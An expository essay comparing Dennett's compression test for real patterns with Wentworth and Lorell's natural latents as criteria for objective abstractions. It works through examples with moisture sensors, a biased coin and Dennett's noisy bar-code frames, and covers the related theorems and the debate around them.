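# Natural abstractions and real patterns as tests of whether an abstraction is objective

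## Two tests for whether an abstraction is objective

An abstraction is a description that keeps some of the information about a system and drops the rest. The temperature of a gas, for example, summarizes the motions of its many molecules in a single number. Other examples are the category "dog" and the glider, a small shape that travels across the grid in the Game of Life, a computer simulation with one simple rule. Philosophers and scientists have long disputed whether abstractions belong to the world or only to the people who describe it. Two proposals turn part of that dispute into something we can calculate.

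The older test comes from the philosophy of mind. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counted a pattern as real if it lets the data be described more briefly than by listing it in full. The newer test comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) single out concepts that can be learned from any one of several separate parts of the world and that account for everything those parts have in common.

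### The same predictions from different concepts

Suppose two moisture sensors sit on roofs at opposite ends of a town. Each reads "wet" on half of all days, and the two agree on 82% of days. Ann explains the readings with rain. In her model, it rains on half of all days and each sensor is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, so the sensors agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Ben's model has no rain. It treats the east sensor's reading as a fair coin toss, which the west sensor matches with probability 0.82. Both models assign the same probability to every possible pair of readings, so no readings from these two sensors could be evidence for one model over the other.

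Models can agree on every falsifiable prediction and still have radically different internal structures, an indeterminacy that Wentworth and Lorell associate with Quine's *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975). If so, it is not obvious what could make "rain" more than Ann's preferred way of talking. Ben's predictions are exactly as successful as hers, so a test of objectivity has to look at some property of the concept other than predictive success.

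### Entropy, latents and description length

Both tests measure information in bits. The entropy of a variable, H, is the average number of bits needed to state its value. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible values, where p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a good code for a long run of tosses uses very few bits for the heads. H(A|B) is the entropy of A that remains once B is known. For example, a fair die has 2.58 bits of entropy, and learning that the number is even leaves three possible faces and 1.58 bits.

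A model's observables, written X1, ..., Xn, are the parts of the world it makes predictions about. A latent variable, or latent, is an unobserved variable that the model introduces to explain the observables. Rain is a latent in Ann's model, with 1 bit of entropy before she looks at anything and 0.47 bits after she reads one sensor. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* keeps the distribution over the observables, P[X], fixed and defines a latent as any further variable Λ attached to them by a rule P[Λ|X]. Many different latents are therefore compatible with the same P[X], which is a probabilistic form of Quine's problem.

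Description length is the number of bits needed to state data in a given code, including the bits for the pattern and for correcting its errors. Take a string of 100 binary digits that alternates 0101... except for three wrong digits. A plain listing takes 100 bits. Suppose a code uses 20 bits for "alternate 0 and 1", 7 bits for the number of errors and 7 bits for the position of each error. The total is 48 bits. With eleven errors, the same code needs 104 bits, more than the plain listing. But a more efficient code could number the roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁴ ways of placing eleven errors among 100 digits and identify the right one in 48 bits. Adding the 27 bits for the pattern and the number of errors gives 75 bits, so the string is still compressible.

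To escape from such accidents of coding, one can take the best code available. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x in a fixed programming language. The language still matters, though within limits. The invariance theorem gives the limit: for any two general-purpose languages U and V there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

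The proof uses an interpreter, written in U, that runs programs written in V. Putting that interpreter in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program for x that is longer by the length of the interpreter. The same works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter, which does not depend on x. If c is 10,000 bits and the data are ten million bits long, the disagreement is at most 0.1% of the length of the data. If the data are only 900 bits long, the theorem puts no useful limit on the disagreement.

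### The compression test

Dennett compared beliefs with centres of gravity. Neither is an object you can pick up, but both are useful for making predictions. He saw that a precise definition does not show that an abstraction is objective. For example, his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, is as well defined as any centre of gravity but has no use.

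Dennett replaced precision with compression. For a frame of 900 black or white dots, a bit map lists the colour of every dot in turn. It takes 900 bits and works for any such frame. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a series as random if the shortest algorithm that produces it has about as many bits as the series itself. Dennett reversed this definition, so that a pattern is real if some description of the data is "more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone can concoct it". The last clause is a large part of what makes the test objective, because it allows a pattern to be real when no creature has noticed it. Dennett still linked patterns to observers. He held that a pattern is by definition a candidate for recognition, and he liked the word for that reason, because it suited the "mild realism" he wanted to defend.

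He also anticipated the trick of giving each frame a proper name and transmitting only the name. He answered that the naming scheme has to be general, and a scheme with names for all possible 900-dot frames needs names up to 900 bits long. This answer doesn't rule out a language that favours one frame. Given a frame R of random dots, one can design a language in which the program "0" prints R, while every other program starts with a 1 and then continues as in the old language. The new language is fully general and needs at most one extra bit for every other frame, yet R now has a one-bit description. The invariance theorem still holds, since an interpreter for the new language has to contain R and is therefore about 900 bits long or more.

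A counting argument limits how much the choice of language matters. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ frames and fewer than 2⁸⁹¹ programs of 890 bits or less, so in any language fewer than one frame in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. A contrived language can change which frames have short programs but cannot make such frames common. For a single short piece of data, however, whether a pattern counts as real still depends on the language, so the test needs a further requirement that excludes contrived languages.

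James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a criterion in 2007, when they built a general metaphysics of science on Dennett's idea. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman restates it as the claim that a real pattern is indispensable to projectible generalisations, which carry over to new cases and so predict and explain. The one-bit description of R fails this test because it implies nothing about the next 900 dots.

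Another objection to the compression test comes from data science, the practice it borrows from. Dennett treated a high-level model as a compressed version of its target's fine-grained behaviour. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that data scientists' actual practice complicates this view and undermines the usual justification for real patterns.

### The redundancy test

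Wentworth and Lorell set two conditions on a latent Λ. Mediation requires the observables to be independent of one another once Λ is known:

P[X1, ..., Xn | Λ] = P[X1|Λ] × ... × P[Xn|Λ].

Λ must then contain all the information that the observables share. Redundancy requires each observable alone to determine Λ, so that H(Λ|Xi) = 0 for every i, or H(Λ|Xi) ≤ ε with a small allowed error ε. Redundancy here means that the same information is present in many places, whereas in Claude Shannon's information theory it means the excess that a compressor removes from a message.

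Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. A constant satisfies redundancy perfectly but explains nothing. The east sensor's reading, which is Ben's model, satisfies mediation between the two sensors, because once that reading is known, it has no further information to share with the other sensor's. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent, which is the smallest variable that mediates and the largest that is redundant. Wentworth and Lorell prove that only natural latents are guaranteed to be a function of whatever mediating latent another agent uses.

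Rain is not a good natural latent when there are only two sensors. Mediation holds exactly because the sensors' errors are independent, but a single sensor leaves 0.47 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about rain. If each roof has five sensors and counts as one observable, either roof alone leaves only about 0.04 bits. Ben can predict as well as Ann by using the full set of east-roof readings as his latent, but the redundancy test distinguishes his latent from rain. The west roof leaves more than 2.3 bits of uncertainty about those readings, because it doesn't show which eastern sensors erred.

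Weak redundancy requires only that the observables still determine the latent when any one of them is left out. With six separate sensors, any five leave about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about rain, so weak redundancy nearly holds, while a single sensor leaves 0.47 bits. The earlier post *Natural Latents The Math* used this weaker form under the name "insensitivity". *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* recommends grouping many small observables into two or three large ones to obtain the strong form, which gives much tighter error bounds. If the six sensors are split into two groups of three, each group leaves 0.14 bits.

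Exact natural latents are rare. Two observables, X1 and X2, have one only if some function of X1 always equals some function of X2 and the two observables are independent given that shared value. Real sensors make errors, so every combination of readings has some chance of occurring. *Natural Latents The Math* notes that when no combination has probability zero, an exact natural latent exists only if the observables are independent, and it then carries no information about them. Almost every case of interest is therefore approximate, and someone has to decide how small ε should be.

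### What the natural abstraction hypothesis adds

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many different minds learning about the same world come to use largely the same abstractions. John Wentworth had been developing it for some years before the 2025 paper. It is a separate claim, because nothing so far implies that any actual mind uses natural latents.

One argument for natural abstractions starts from language. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, and Wentworth and Lorell infer that babies must do nearly all the work of finding candidate meanings before they hear the word. A one-megabyte image has 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images. Learning an arbitrary rule for which of them show a dog would take about that many labelled examples. A child who needs only five must already share a short list of candidates with the adults around it. This is good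 evidence that humans divide the world into similar categories, but weaker evidence about minds with other bodies and histories. Evidence about those minds has to come from other sources, such as separately trained neural networks.

In a 2023 review of Wentworth's work, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan separated two claims that readers tended to conflate. The universality hypothesis is that minds converge on similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that these abstractions can be described mathematically as functions of information that many parts of a system carry. Either could be true without the other. Minds might converge for reasons unrelated to redundancy, such as a shared evolutionary past, or redundancy might pick out a well-defined body of information that most minds ignore.

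Their example of a spinning gear shows a further gap. An observer can work out the gear's speed of rotation and its temperature from any patch of it. The same patch also gives the square of the speed times the temperature, and countless other mixtures that nobody has a concept for. Convergence requires minds to settle on a fairly discrete set of concepts. Redundancy picks out a body of information, but does not by itself favour speed and temperature over other ways of expressing the same facts.

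Jenner, Lang and Chan had several objections to the mathematics in 2023. Information theory doesn't account for how much computation a function requires. One variable can completely determine another through a function that no feasible computer could invert, and two minds whose concepts were related this way would hardly understand each other. Many of the results held only in infinite limits, but a gear's speed matters a few feet away and is lost in noise in another galaxy. No theorem supported several of the central claims, and major experiments had still not been done almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis.

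Wentworth conceded most of this. He agreed about computation and finite systems, and said both had become his main work. He also withdrew a claim that the relevant summaries must be small, saying he had been "a bit overexcited" at the time. He conceded less about experiments, replying that he had run simple checks on small image-recognition networks and was trying to find the right theory quickly rather than produce results that were easy to defend. The 2025 theorems partly address the weakness about limits, since they apply to as few as two observables and include explicit error terms. They still don't account for how much computation is needed, and Wentworth and Lorell present the convergence of minds as something their results suggest rather than prove.

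### Five ways to depend on an observer

When we call an abstraction observer-independent, we make at least five claims, because the verdict might change with the coding language, the error tolerated, the sensors, the observer's goals, or how the world is divided into parts. An abstraction can do well on some of these and badly on others, so it makes sense to check them one at a time.

The choice of coding language directly affects the compression test, by at most the constant in the invariance theorem. It doesn't affect the redundancy test in its pure form, because relabeling a variable's values doesn't change entropies. The redundancy test depends instead on a probability distribution over the observables, which Wentworth and Lorell assume the agents already agree on.

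Both tests depend on how much error one tolerates. Under the compression test, one can list every exception to a pattern, report only how many there are, or ignore them, and Dennett thought each approach legitimate for some purposes. Under the redundancy test, the tolerance is ε, and rain counts as natural over two groups of three sensors if one accepts 0.2 bits of uncertainty but not if one accepts only 0.1.

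Dennett wrote that creatures with other sense organs might see at a glance patterns that are invisible to us, and that those patterns "would be there all along". Training also affects which patterns people can see. Expert chess players recall a position from a real game with great accuracy, but do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random. Ladyman sets a stricter test, requiring a real object to show up in several independent kinds of measurement. For natural latents, an agent's sensors determine its observables, so two agents with different senses can compare concepts only over the observables they share.

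Neither test includes goals in its formulas, but goals influence which data people choose to model. In an example Dennett borrows from the philosopher William Wimsatt, an insect-eating bird tracks individual insects, while an anteater averages over an area full of ants. Both use real patterns, but with different amounts of effort and error. Wentworth expects goals to make little difference because most details have little effect far away. A mouse running from a cat doesn't need to know how each of the cat's hairs moves, because the effects of those movements are lost in noise. The cat's position and direction, however, matter to nearly anything nearby, whatever its goals.

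The remaining issue is the division into parts, where the redundancy test is most vulnerable. The compression test is less affected, because regrouping the data by a simple rule adds only the few bits of program that state the rule. For redundancy, Jenner, Lang and Chan describe two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. In a small version of their example, both positions are positive or both are negative with equal chance, and each distance from zero is 1 or 2, chosen independently. The side is a perfect natural latent over the two positions, because either particle reveals it and the positions are independent once it is known. Physicists often describe such a system instead by its centre of mass and the displacement from one particle to the other. The displacement reveals nothing about the side. The new pair of variables has a different perfect natural latent, which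 is whether the particles are in the same place, and neither position reveals that on its own.

Wentworth disagreed, replying that the local, causal structure of the universe strongly favours one way of dividing it up. He argued that recoding what happens inside a single small region changes nothing that matters, and that no sensible description scrambles together several regions far apart, nor do an animal's senses deliver the world in that form. A comment under *Natural Latents The Math* agrees and adds that sensors and limbs have locations, which forces some of the division on any agent that has them. Jenner, Lang and Chan objected that the centre of mass is a reasonable variable even though it mixes the positions of particles that may be far apart. They also pointed out that a long series of local recodings with overlapping regions can add up to one that is not local. The 2025 theorems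 do not settle this disagreement, because Wentworth and Lorell assume from the start that the two agents can agree on some way to break the world into observables.

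## A coin of unknown bias

Ann and Ben, who modelled the two moisture sensors, now watch someone flip a coin 2,000 times. Neither knows how the coin is weighted. Ann's model contains a latent, the bias θ, which is the coin's chance of landing heads. Before the first flip she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Ben's model has no bias in it. He predicts each flip from the earlier ones, and after h heads in k flips he puts the chance of another head at (h + 1)/(k + 2). Laplace derived this rule from Ann's assumptions, so the two models agree about every possible sequence. For a particular sequence of N flips with k heads, both give the probability

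P = 1 / [(N + 1) × C(N, k)],

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to place k heads among N flips.

Let X1 be the first 1,000 flips and X2 the other 1,000. The bias mediates between them exactly. Someone who doesn't know the bias learns a lot about X2 from seeing 700 heads in X1, but someone who already knows the bias is 0.7 learns nothing more. Redundancy holds approximately, because the share of heads in either batch alone is a good estimate of the bias, rarely off by more than 0.03.

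### How precisely the batches agree

No finite number of flips can determine a coin's bias exactly. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, which treats a biased die rolled in two batches of 1,000, therefore claims only that each batch determines the bias "to reasonable precision". To decide what precision is reasonable, we need to measure how much information the batches share. The information shared by two variables, written I(X1; X2), is the amount by which learning one reduces the entropy of the other, H(X1) − H(X1|X2). It is zero exactly when the two are independent. I(X1; X2|Λ) is the same quantity when Λ is already known, so mediation requires it to be zero.

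Under Ann's assumptions, the first batch has about 726 bits of entropy, and learning the second batch removes only 3.9 of them. The table gives approximate figures for five candidate latents, each of which Ann could compute from the first batch.

| Candidate latent | Bits it carries | Bits of it that the second batch leaves unknown | Bits the batches still share, given the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
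| A constant | 0 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Which side came up more often | 1 | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| Share of heads, in ten equal classes | 3.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Share of heads, in fifty equal classes | 5.6 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Every flip, in order | 726 | 722 | 0 |

Coarse classes satisfy redundancy well and mediation badly, and fine classes do the opposite. The sum of the two errors is smallest at about sixteen classes, where it is still about 1.3 bits. Longer batches don't reduce this minimum. With four times as many flips, each estimate is twice as precise, so Ann can use twice as many classes. Her latent then carries one more bit of information, with the same errors as before. The errors shrink only as a fraction of the information in the latent, so whether the bias counts as natural depends on whether one states the tolerance in bits or as a percentage of that information.

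The result also depends on what Ann believes before the first flip. Suppose she knows the mint makes only two kinds of coin, with biases 0.3 and 0.7, in equal numbers. The kind of coin then carries 1 bit and mediates exactly. The chance of inferring the wrong kind from a batch of 1,000 flips is below 1 in 10³⁷. A distinction between a few well-separated kinds can therefore be a much better natural latent than a quantity that varies continuously.

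The exact share of heads in all 2,000 flips would not work as Ann's latent, because the number of heads in one batch would then reveal the number in the other. If she knows that there were 1,400 heads in total, 690 heads in the first batch mean exactly 710 in the second. Given the exact total, the batches share about 5.1 bits on average, more than they share when she knows nothing. In *Natural Latents The Math*, Wentworth and Lorell make the same point with a die, where the exact frequencies and all the rolls but one reveal the missing roll. To mediate, a latent has to leave out the digits that can't be confirmed from a single batch. Wentworth and Lorell also note that two single flips have no good natural latent, because one flip gives too little information about the bias.

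### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The main theorem concerns two latents, Λ and Λ′, which may come from different models. If Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and X1 and X2 each determine Λ′ on their own, then Λ determines Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell call this "Mediator Determines Redund".

With two observables and no errors, the proof takes a few lines. By redundancy, there are functions f1 and f2 such that Λ′ = f1(X1) = f2(X2). Fix a value λ of the mediator. X1 and X2 are then independent, and so are f1(X1) and f2(X2). But these two quantities are always equal, so for any value a,

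P[Λ′ = a | λ] = P[f1(X1) = a and f2(X2) = a | λ]

= P[f1(X1) = a | λ] × P[f2(X2) = a | λ]

= P[Λ′ = a | λ]².

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so given Λ = λ, each possible value of Λ′ has probability 0 or 1. Since these probabilities sum to 1, exactly one value has probability 1, which makes Λ′ a function of Λ.

When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1) + H(Λ′|X2).

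To see why, suppose someone knows Λ. Their remaining uncertainty about Λ′ has two parts. The first is the uncertainty that would remain even after seeing X1, which is at most H(Λ′|X1). The second is the information that Λ′ shares with X1, given Λ. This is at most the information that X2 and Λ′ together share with X1, which equals I(X1; X2|Λ) plus whatever Λ′ adds to X2. Λ′ can add at most H(Λ′|X2), the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing X2.

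*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* proves the same bound with diagrams that show which variables depend on which. Its main tool is the "dangly bit" lemma. If X determines Y to within some error, one can attach a copy of Y to X in any diagram that contains X, and the new diagram's error is at most that error plus the original diagram's error. The proof applies the lemma twice, once for each observable.

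Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with the coin. Their Λ is the bias, with Ann's uniform distribution over its values, and their Λ′ is the median of the first batch, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. Mediation holds exactly. The first batch determines its own median, and the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins. A batch of 1,000 flips locates the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so for roughly 6% of coins the second batch leaves the first batch's median close to a toss-up, with about 1 bit of uncertainty.

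If we allow the larger error for both batches, the theorem bounds the uncertainty that the bias leaves about the median at 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave a sharper bound as an exercise. Since the first batch has no error, the sum is 0 + 0 + 0.058. Calculating the uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits, so the general bound is about three times too large here. The median is not a natural latent, because the batches still share 2.9 bits once Ann knows it.

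### Smallest, largest and unique

The special properties of natural latents follow from the theorem. Suppose Λ satisfies both conditions. Because Λ is redundant, every other mediator determines it, so Λ is the smallest mediator. Because Λ also mediates, it determines every other redundant latent, so it is the largest redundant latent. Here, one variable is smaller than another if it is a function of the other. This is stricter than comparing bit counts, and many pairs of variables cannot be ordered this way.

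If Λ and Λ′ are both natural latents over the same observables, each determines the other. They can differ only in how they label the same set of possibilities, as the chance of heads, the chance of tails and the odds of heads do. If the latents are only approximate, each leaves at most a limited number of bits unknown about the other. Uniqueness matters for objectivity because two people who find a natural latent over the same observables must find the same one, though it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

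### What Ann can guarantee about Ben

Translatability means that Ann's latent is a function of Ben's. Ann wants a latent that translates whichever latent Ben uses, as long as his mediates between the same two observables. Wentworth and Lorell prove that natural latents, and only natural latents, guarantee this.

One direction again follows from the minimality result. Every mediator determines Ann's natural latent, and Ben's latent is a mediator. For example, Ben predicts flips without any concept of a bias. After 1,000 flips, he needs to remember only how many were heads. Given that number, the order of the earlier flips doesn't help predict the later ones, so the number mediates between the batches. Ann can indeed tell from it which of her ten classes applies.

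For the other direction, suppose that Ann's latent mediates and translates from every latent Ben could choose. Ben could choose X1 itself, which always mediates, just as the east sensor's reading did. Ann's latent must therefore be a function of X1. Ben could also choose X2, so her latent must be a function of X2 as well. Her latent therefore meets the redundancy condition, and since it also mediates, it is natural. Ann's latent has to mediate because otherwise she could choose a constant, which translates perfectly from anything.

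Both directions also hold approximately. If Ann never loses more than ε bits in translation, neither batch leaves more than ε bits of her latent unknown. Conversely, if each batch leaves at most ε bits unknown, she never loses more than 2ε bits in translation, plus the error in Ben's mediation.

### What the theorem assumes and leaves out

Ann and Ben must assign the same probabilities to X1 and X2, although they may disagree about everything else. Agents whose predictions differ slightly need separate treatment. This matters for one use Wentworth and Lorell propose, checking whether a scientific concept will survive a change of theory. If the old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and its concept is a natural latent over them, then any later theory that fully explains what the two parts have in common must contain the concept in some form. They have in mind cases like general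 relativity, which has to reduce to Newtonian gravity in the right limit. But new theories usually change some predictions, if only slightly, so the exact theorem will rarely apply to them.

Ann and Ben must also divide the data in the same way. Suppose Ben keeps X1 but replaces X2 with a list of whether each flip in the second batch matches the corresponding flip in the first. Together, his two observables contain the same information as Ann's. But coins with biases 0.3 and 0.7 both match 58% of the time, so Ben can't tell them apart from the list of matches alone. Mediation also fails, because with a bias of 0.7, a head in the first batch makes a match more likely than a tail does. Even for someone who knows the bias, Ben's observables share about 100 bits. Ann can divide the flips differently, for example into odd-numbered and even-numbered ones, and the bias works just as well as before,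 as long as both groups are large and each flip's result stays within one group.

The third assumption is that Ben's latents mediate, meaning that they account for all the dependence between the batches. If his model links the batches directly, his latents need not contain anything about the bias.

When all three assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees that Ben's latent determines Ann's, but not that hers determines his. His might be the entire first batch, with 726 bits. If he stores that batch in scrambled form, she may be unable to recover her latent from it. Ann also can't use the theorem to find out which of Ben's words or internal variables to look at. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

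### Latents with noise of their own

Earlier work on natural latents used a looser form of redundancy. A stochastic natural latent has to mediate between the batches, but neither batch has to determine it. Each batch only has to contain all the information about the latent that the two contain together, so that I(Λ; X1|X2) and I(Λ; X2|X1) are zero or small. A deterministic natural latent meets the stricter condition that H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2) are small. Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, because I(Λ; X1|X2) is at most H(Λ|X2), and likewise with the batches swapped.

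The looser definition allows a latent to include private noise. Ann's latent could combine the bias with the toss of an unrelated coin and still be as good a stochastic natural latent as the bias alone, even though neither batch of flips reveals the toss. Wentworth and Lorell used stochastic latents in the March 2025 version of their paper, so they needed an extra condition. Ann's and Ben's latents had to be independent of each other given the observables, because neither model specifies how Ann's private noise is related to Ben's. Their conclusion was also weaker, since Ben's latent would contain all the information about the flips that Ann's does, but would not necessarily reveal the value of Ann's latent. The September version removed both complications by requiring deterministic redundancy.

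If there are no errors, the stricter definition excludes nothing important. Both observables imply the same probability distribution over the values of any exact stochastic natural latent, and that distribution can be used as a deterministic natural latent. In April 2025, *$500 Bounty Problem* offered a reward for determining whether a similar result holds for approximate latents. A comment on that post explains why one would expect it to. If a latent's first bit carries most of the useful information and its later bits are mostly noise, one can keep only the first bit and lose very little.

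*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, posted on 22 August 2025, presented a proof and predicted that it would be foundational for nearly all later work on the subject. The proof turned a stochastic latent into a deterministic one in steps that were each supposed to multiply the error by at most a small factor. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred and Jeremy describe working through the proof for about 20 hours, hoping to improve the bound, and finding that one step was invalid. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples to show that this step could multiply the error without limit.

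Alfred and Jeremy still thought that the claim itself was true. They tested it numerically, adding up each latent's errors on all three conditions. For pairs of two-valued observables, the best deterministic latent's total error was never more than about 1.82 times the best stochastic latent's, and searches over three-valued observables found no larger ratio. They could not prove the claim in general. One of their approaches relied on the simplest deterministic latents, a constant and a copy of either observable. A comment on their post shows why these are not enough. If two strings of random digits have identical first halves and independent second halves, the shared half is a perfect natural latent, but a constant and a copy both have large errors.

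A new proof followed on 11 August 2026. Lorell produced it with the help of language models, and the proof-checking program Lean verified it. It shows that the deterministic total is at most 1,771 times the stochastic one, and contributors soon reduced that factor to 96. Even the reduced factor is far too loose to be useful for the coin. The exact bias has a stochastic total of 1 bit, because it mediates perfectly and each batch adds half a bit of information about the bias to what the other batch provides. The theorem therefore guarantees only that some deterministic latent has a total error of at most 96 bits. A constant already achieves 3.9 bits, and a latent that records which of ten classes the share of heads falls into achieves 1.4.

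The theorems in the September 2025 paper do not depend on either proof. They assume deterministic redundancy, and the argument above uses only that assumption. If the conjecture had been false, the theorems would still have been correct, but there might have been useful stochastic latents they didn't apply to.

### The compression verdict

Suppose 1,400 of the 2,000 flips land heads, 690 in the first batch and 710 in the second. Listing each flip takes 2,000 bits. A shorter code uses 11.0 bits for the number of heads, which could be anything from 0 to 2,000, and another 1,756.9 bits for which arrangement of 1,400 heads occurred. The total is 1,767.9 bits, 232 fewer than the listing.

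This is the best code for both Ann and Ben, because ideal code length depends only on probabilities and they assign the same ones. By the compression test, the flips therefore contain a real pattern, but the test gives no reason to prefer the model that mentions a bias over the one that doesn't. The pattern is also very unlikely to be an accident, since the chance that a fair coin would produce a sequence that this code shortens by 232 bits or more is at most 2⁻²³².

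A sufficiently awkward coding language could still cancel the whole saving. With 20,000 flips and the same share of heads, the saving grows to about 2,370 bits, so a language would have to be much more awkward to cancel it.

If Ann had known in advance that the bias was 0.7, her best code for the flips would have taken 1,762.6 bits. Not knowing it adds only 5.3 bits, close to half of log₂(2,000), which is 5.5. To see why, suppose she rounds the bias to the nearest point on a grid before encoding n flips. An error of δ in the bias θ lengthens the code by about nδ²/(2θ(1 − θ) ln 2) bits. A coarser grid therefore takes more bits to encode the flips, but a finer one takes more bits to specify the chosen point. For a bias near 0.7 and 2,000 flips, the best spacing is about 0.035. Specifying one of the roughly 28 points takes 4.8 bits, and rounding adds another 0.7 on average, for a total of 5.5.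 With four times as many flips, the best spacing is half as wide and specifying a point takes one more bit, so the number of extra bits grows as half of log₂(n).

For a coin with a bias of 0.7, the shares of heads in two batches of 1,000 flips typically differ by about 0.02. The best grid for compression has points 0.035 apart, and the sixteen classes that minimise the total error of a natural latent are each about 0.06 wide. These figures differ, but all three halve when the number of flips quadruples. The two tests therefore give the same answer about which digits of the bias describe the coin itself. A third decimal place would take more bits to record than it saved, and it would usually be different in the other batch.

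### Bits that a natural latent saves

There is a general reason for some of this agreement. Suppose Λ is an exact natural latent over n observables. Each observable determines Λ, so its entropy splits into two parts:

H(Xi) = H(Λ) + H(Xi|Λ).

Coding the observables separately therefore means stating Λ n times. A joint code can state Λ once and then add whatever else each observable contains. Mediation ensures that these remainders are independent, so

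H(X1, ..., Xn) = H(Λ) + H(X1|Λ) + ... + H(Xn|Λ).

Subtracting this from the sum of the separate entropies gives a saving of (n − 1)H(Λ) bits. For example, the two particles are always on the same side of zero, each at distance 1 or 2. Each position has 2 bits of entropy, so coding them separately takes 4 bits. A joint code takes 3 bits, 1 for the shared side and 1 for each distance. The saving is (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 bit.

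Redundancy alone guarantees at least this saving, because any dependence that Λ does not explain shortens the joint code further. If the observables determine Λ only approximately, the saving is at least (n − 1)H(Λ) minus the sum of the errors H(Λ|Xi). For the ten classes of the share of heads, this lower bound is 3.3 − 0.4 = 2.9 bits, and the batches actually share 3.9 bits.

A plain listing is never shorter on average than the best separate codes, so a non-trivial exact natural latent implies that the data are compressible. An approximate one also implies this if it carries more bits than the errors take away. These results hold on average over a known distribution, and a particular data set may compress better or worse. Compressible data need not have a non-trivial natural latent, as the glider example will show.

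The saving from a shared latent can be a small part of the total saving. If Ann encodes each batch of the 2,000 flips separately, stating its own number of heads, she needs 1,771.5 bits. Treating the flips as one sequence saves only 3.6 bits more. The other 228 bits saved come from the excess of heads within each batch, which Ann could detect from either batch alone.

Suppose instead that the first batch has 600 heads and the second 800. The total is still 1,400, so the code with a single count still takes 1,767.9 bits, 232 fewer than the plain listing. By that comparison, one bias for all 2,000 flips is as real a pattern as before. But encoding the batches separately now takes only 1,702.5 bits, which is strong evidence that someone swapped the coin. The redundancy test also rejects a single bias for flips like these, because each batch gives a misleading estimate of the other's bias. Compression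 rejects it only if Ann compares the single bias with a rival description as well as with the plain listing.

The choice of comparison can also matter in the other direction, as it does when the coin turns out to be fair. With 500 heads in each batch, the code with a single count takes 2,005 bits, 5 more than the plain listing. Measured against the listing, there is no pattern, even though both batches have the same proportion of heads. But separate codes for the two batches would take 2,009 bits, so stating the bias once still saves 4 bits over stating it twice.

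## Dennett's noisy bar patterns

Dennett introduced his compression test with six small pictures, which he called frames A to F. One program made them all by printing ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white across each row, and flipping some of the dots at random. Without the flips, each frame would be a strip of nine squares, five black and four white, as described in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs* (Brons, 2019). Dennett named this pattern "bar code". The frames differ only in how many dots the program flipped. Notes on the reprint in *Emergence* (Bedau and Humphreys, 2008) list the rates as 1% for D, 10% for B, 25% for both A and C, 33% for E and 50% for F.

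### The description length of each frame

Listing every dot in any frame takes 900 bits. Suppose another code uses 30 bits to describe the bar code pattern, 10 bits to give the number of flipped dots, and as many bits as it needs to identify those dots. If the program flipped exactly the stated share of dots, the totals are as follows.

| Frame | Flipped dots | Bits to identify them | Total bits | Bits saved |
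|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 9 | 70 | 110 | 790 |
| B | 90 | 418 | 458 | 442 |
| A and C | 225 | 725 | 765 | 135 |
| E | 297 | 818 | 858 | 42 |
| F | 450 | 895 | 935 | −35 |

Dennett listed the exceptions one at a time ("dots 57, 88, . . ."). At 10 bits each, this saves space for frame D but not for frame B. He allowed for better codes. The code in the table numbers the possible arrangements of flipped dots, and with it every frame except F contains a real pattern. Frame E passes only narrowly, and would fail in a language that needed 75 bits to state the bar code pattern.

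Nobody can see the bars in frame F, and Dennett asked readers to take his word that the same program made it. No cleverer code could recover the bars either, because flipping each dot with probability one half makes every arrangement of dots equally likely, whatever the starting pattern.

### Two observers and two patterns

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses bar code and expects it to be wrong about a third of the time, as in frame E. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so his pattern is more complicated but wrong only 5% of the time. Brown tells Jones that bar code is a mere appearance, and Jones replies that he is making a lot of money with it.

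Suppose a gambler bets at even odds, is wrong with probability p, and always stakes the fraction of his money that makes it grow fastest in the long run. His money will then double an average of 1 − H(p) times per bet, where H(p) is the entropy of a coin with bias p. Brown's money doubles every 1.4 bets and Jones's every 12. Jones can still keep up if his simpler method lets him place more than eight bets in the time Brown needs for one.

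The same entropies imply that Brown's corrections over 900 dots take about 566 fewer bits than Jones's, so Brown has the shorter description if his pattern takes less than 566 extra bits to state. Compression can therefore rank the two patterns, but Dennett's test only requires a pattern to give a shorter description than the plain listing, and both can do that. He thought the choice between them depends on practical matters, such as how dangerous errors are and how much effort the observer can spare.

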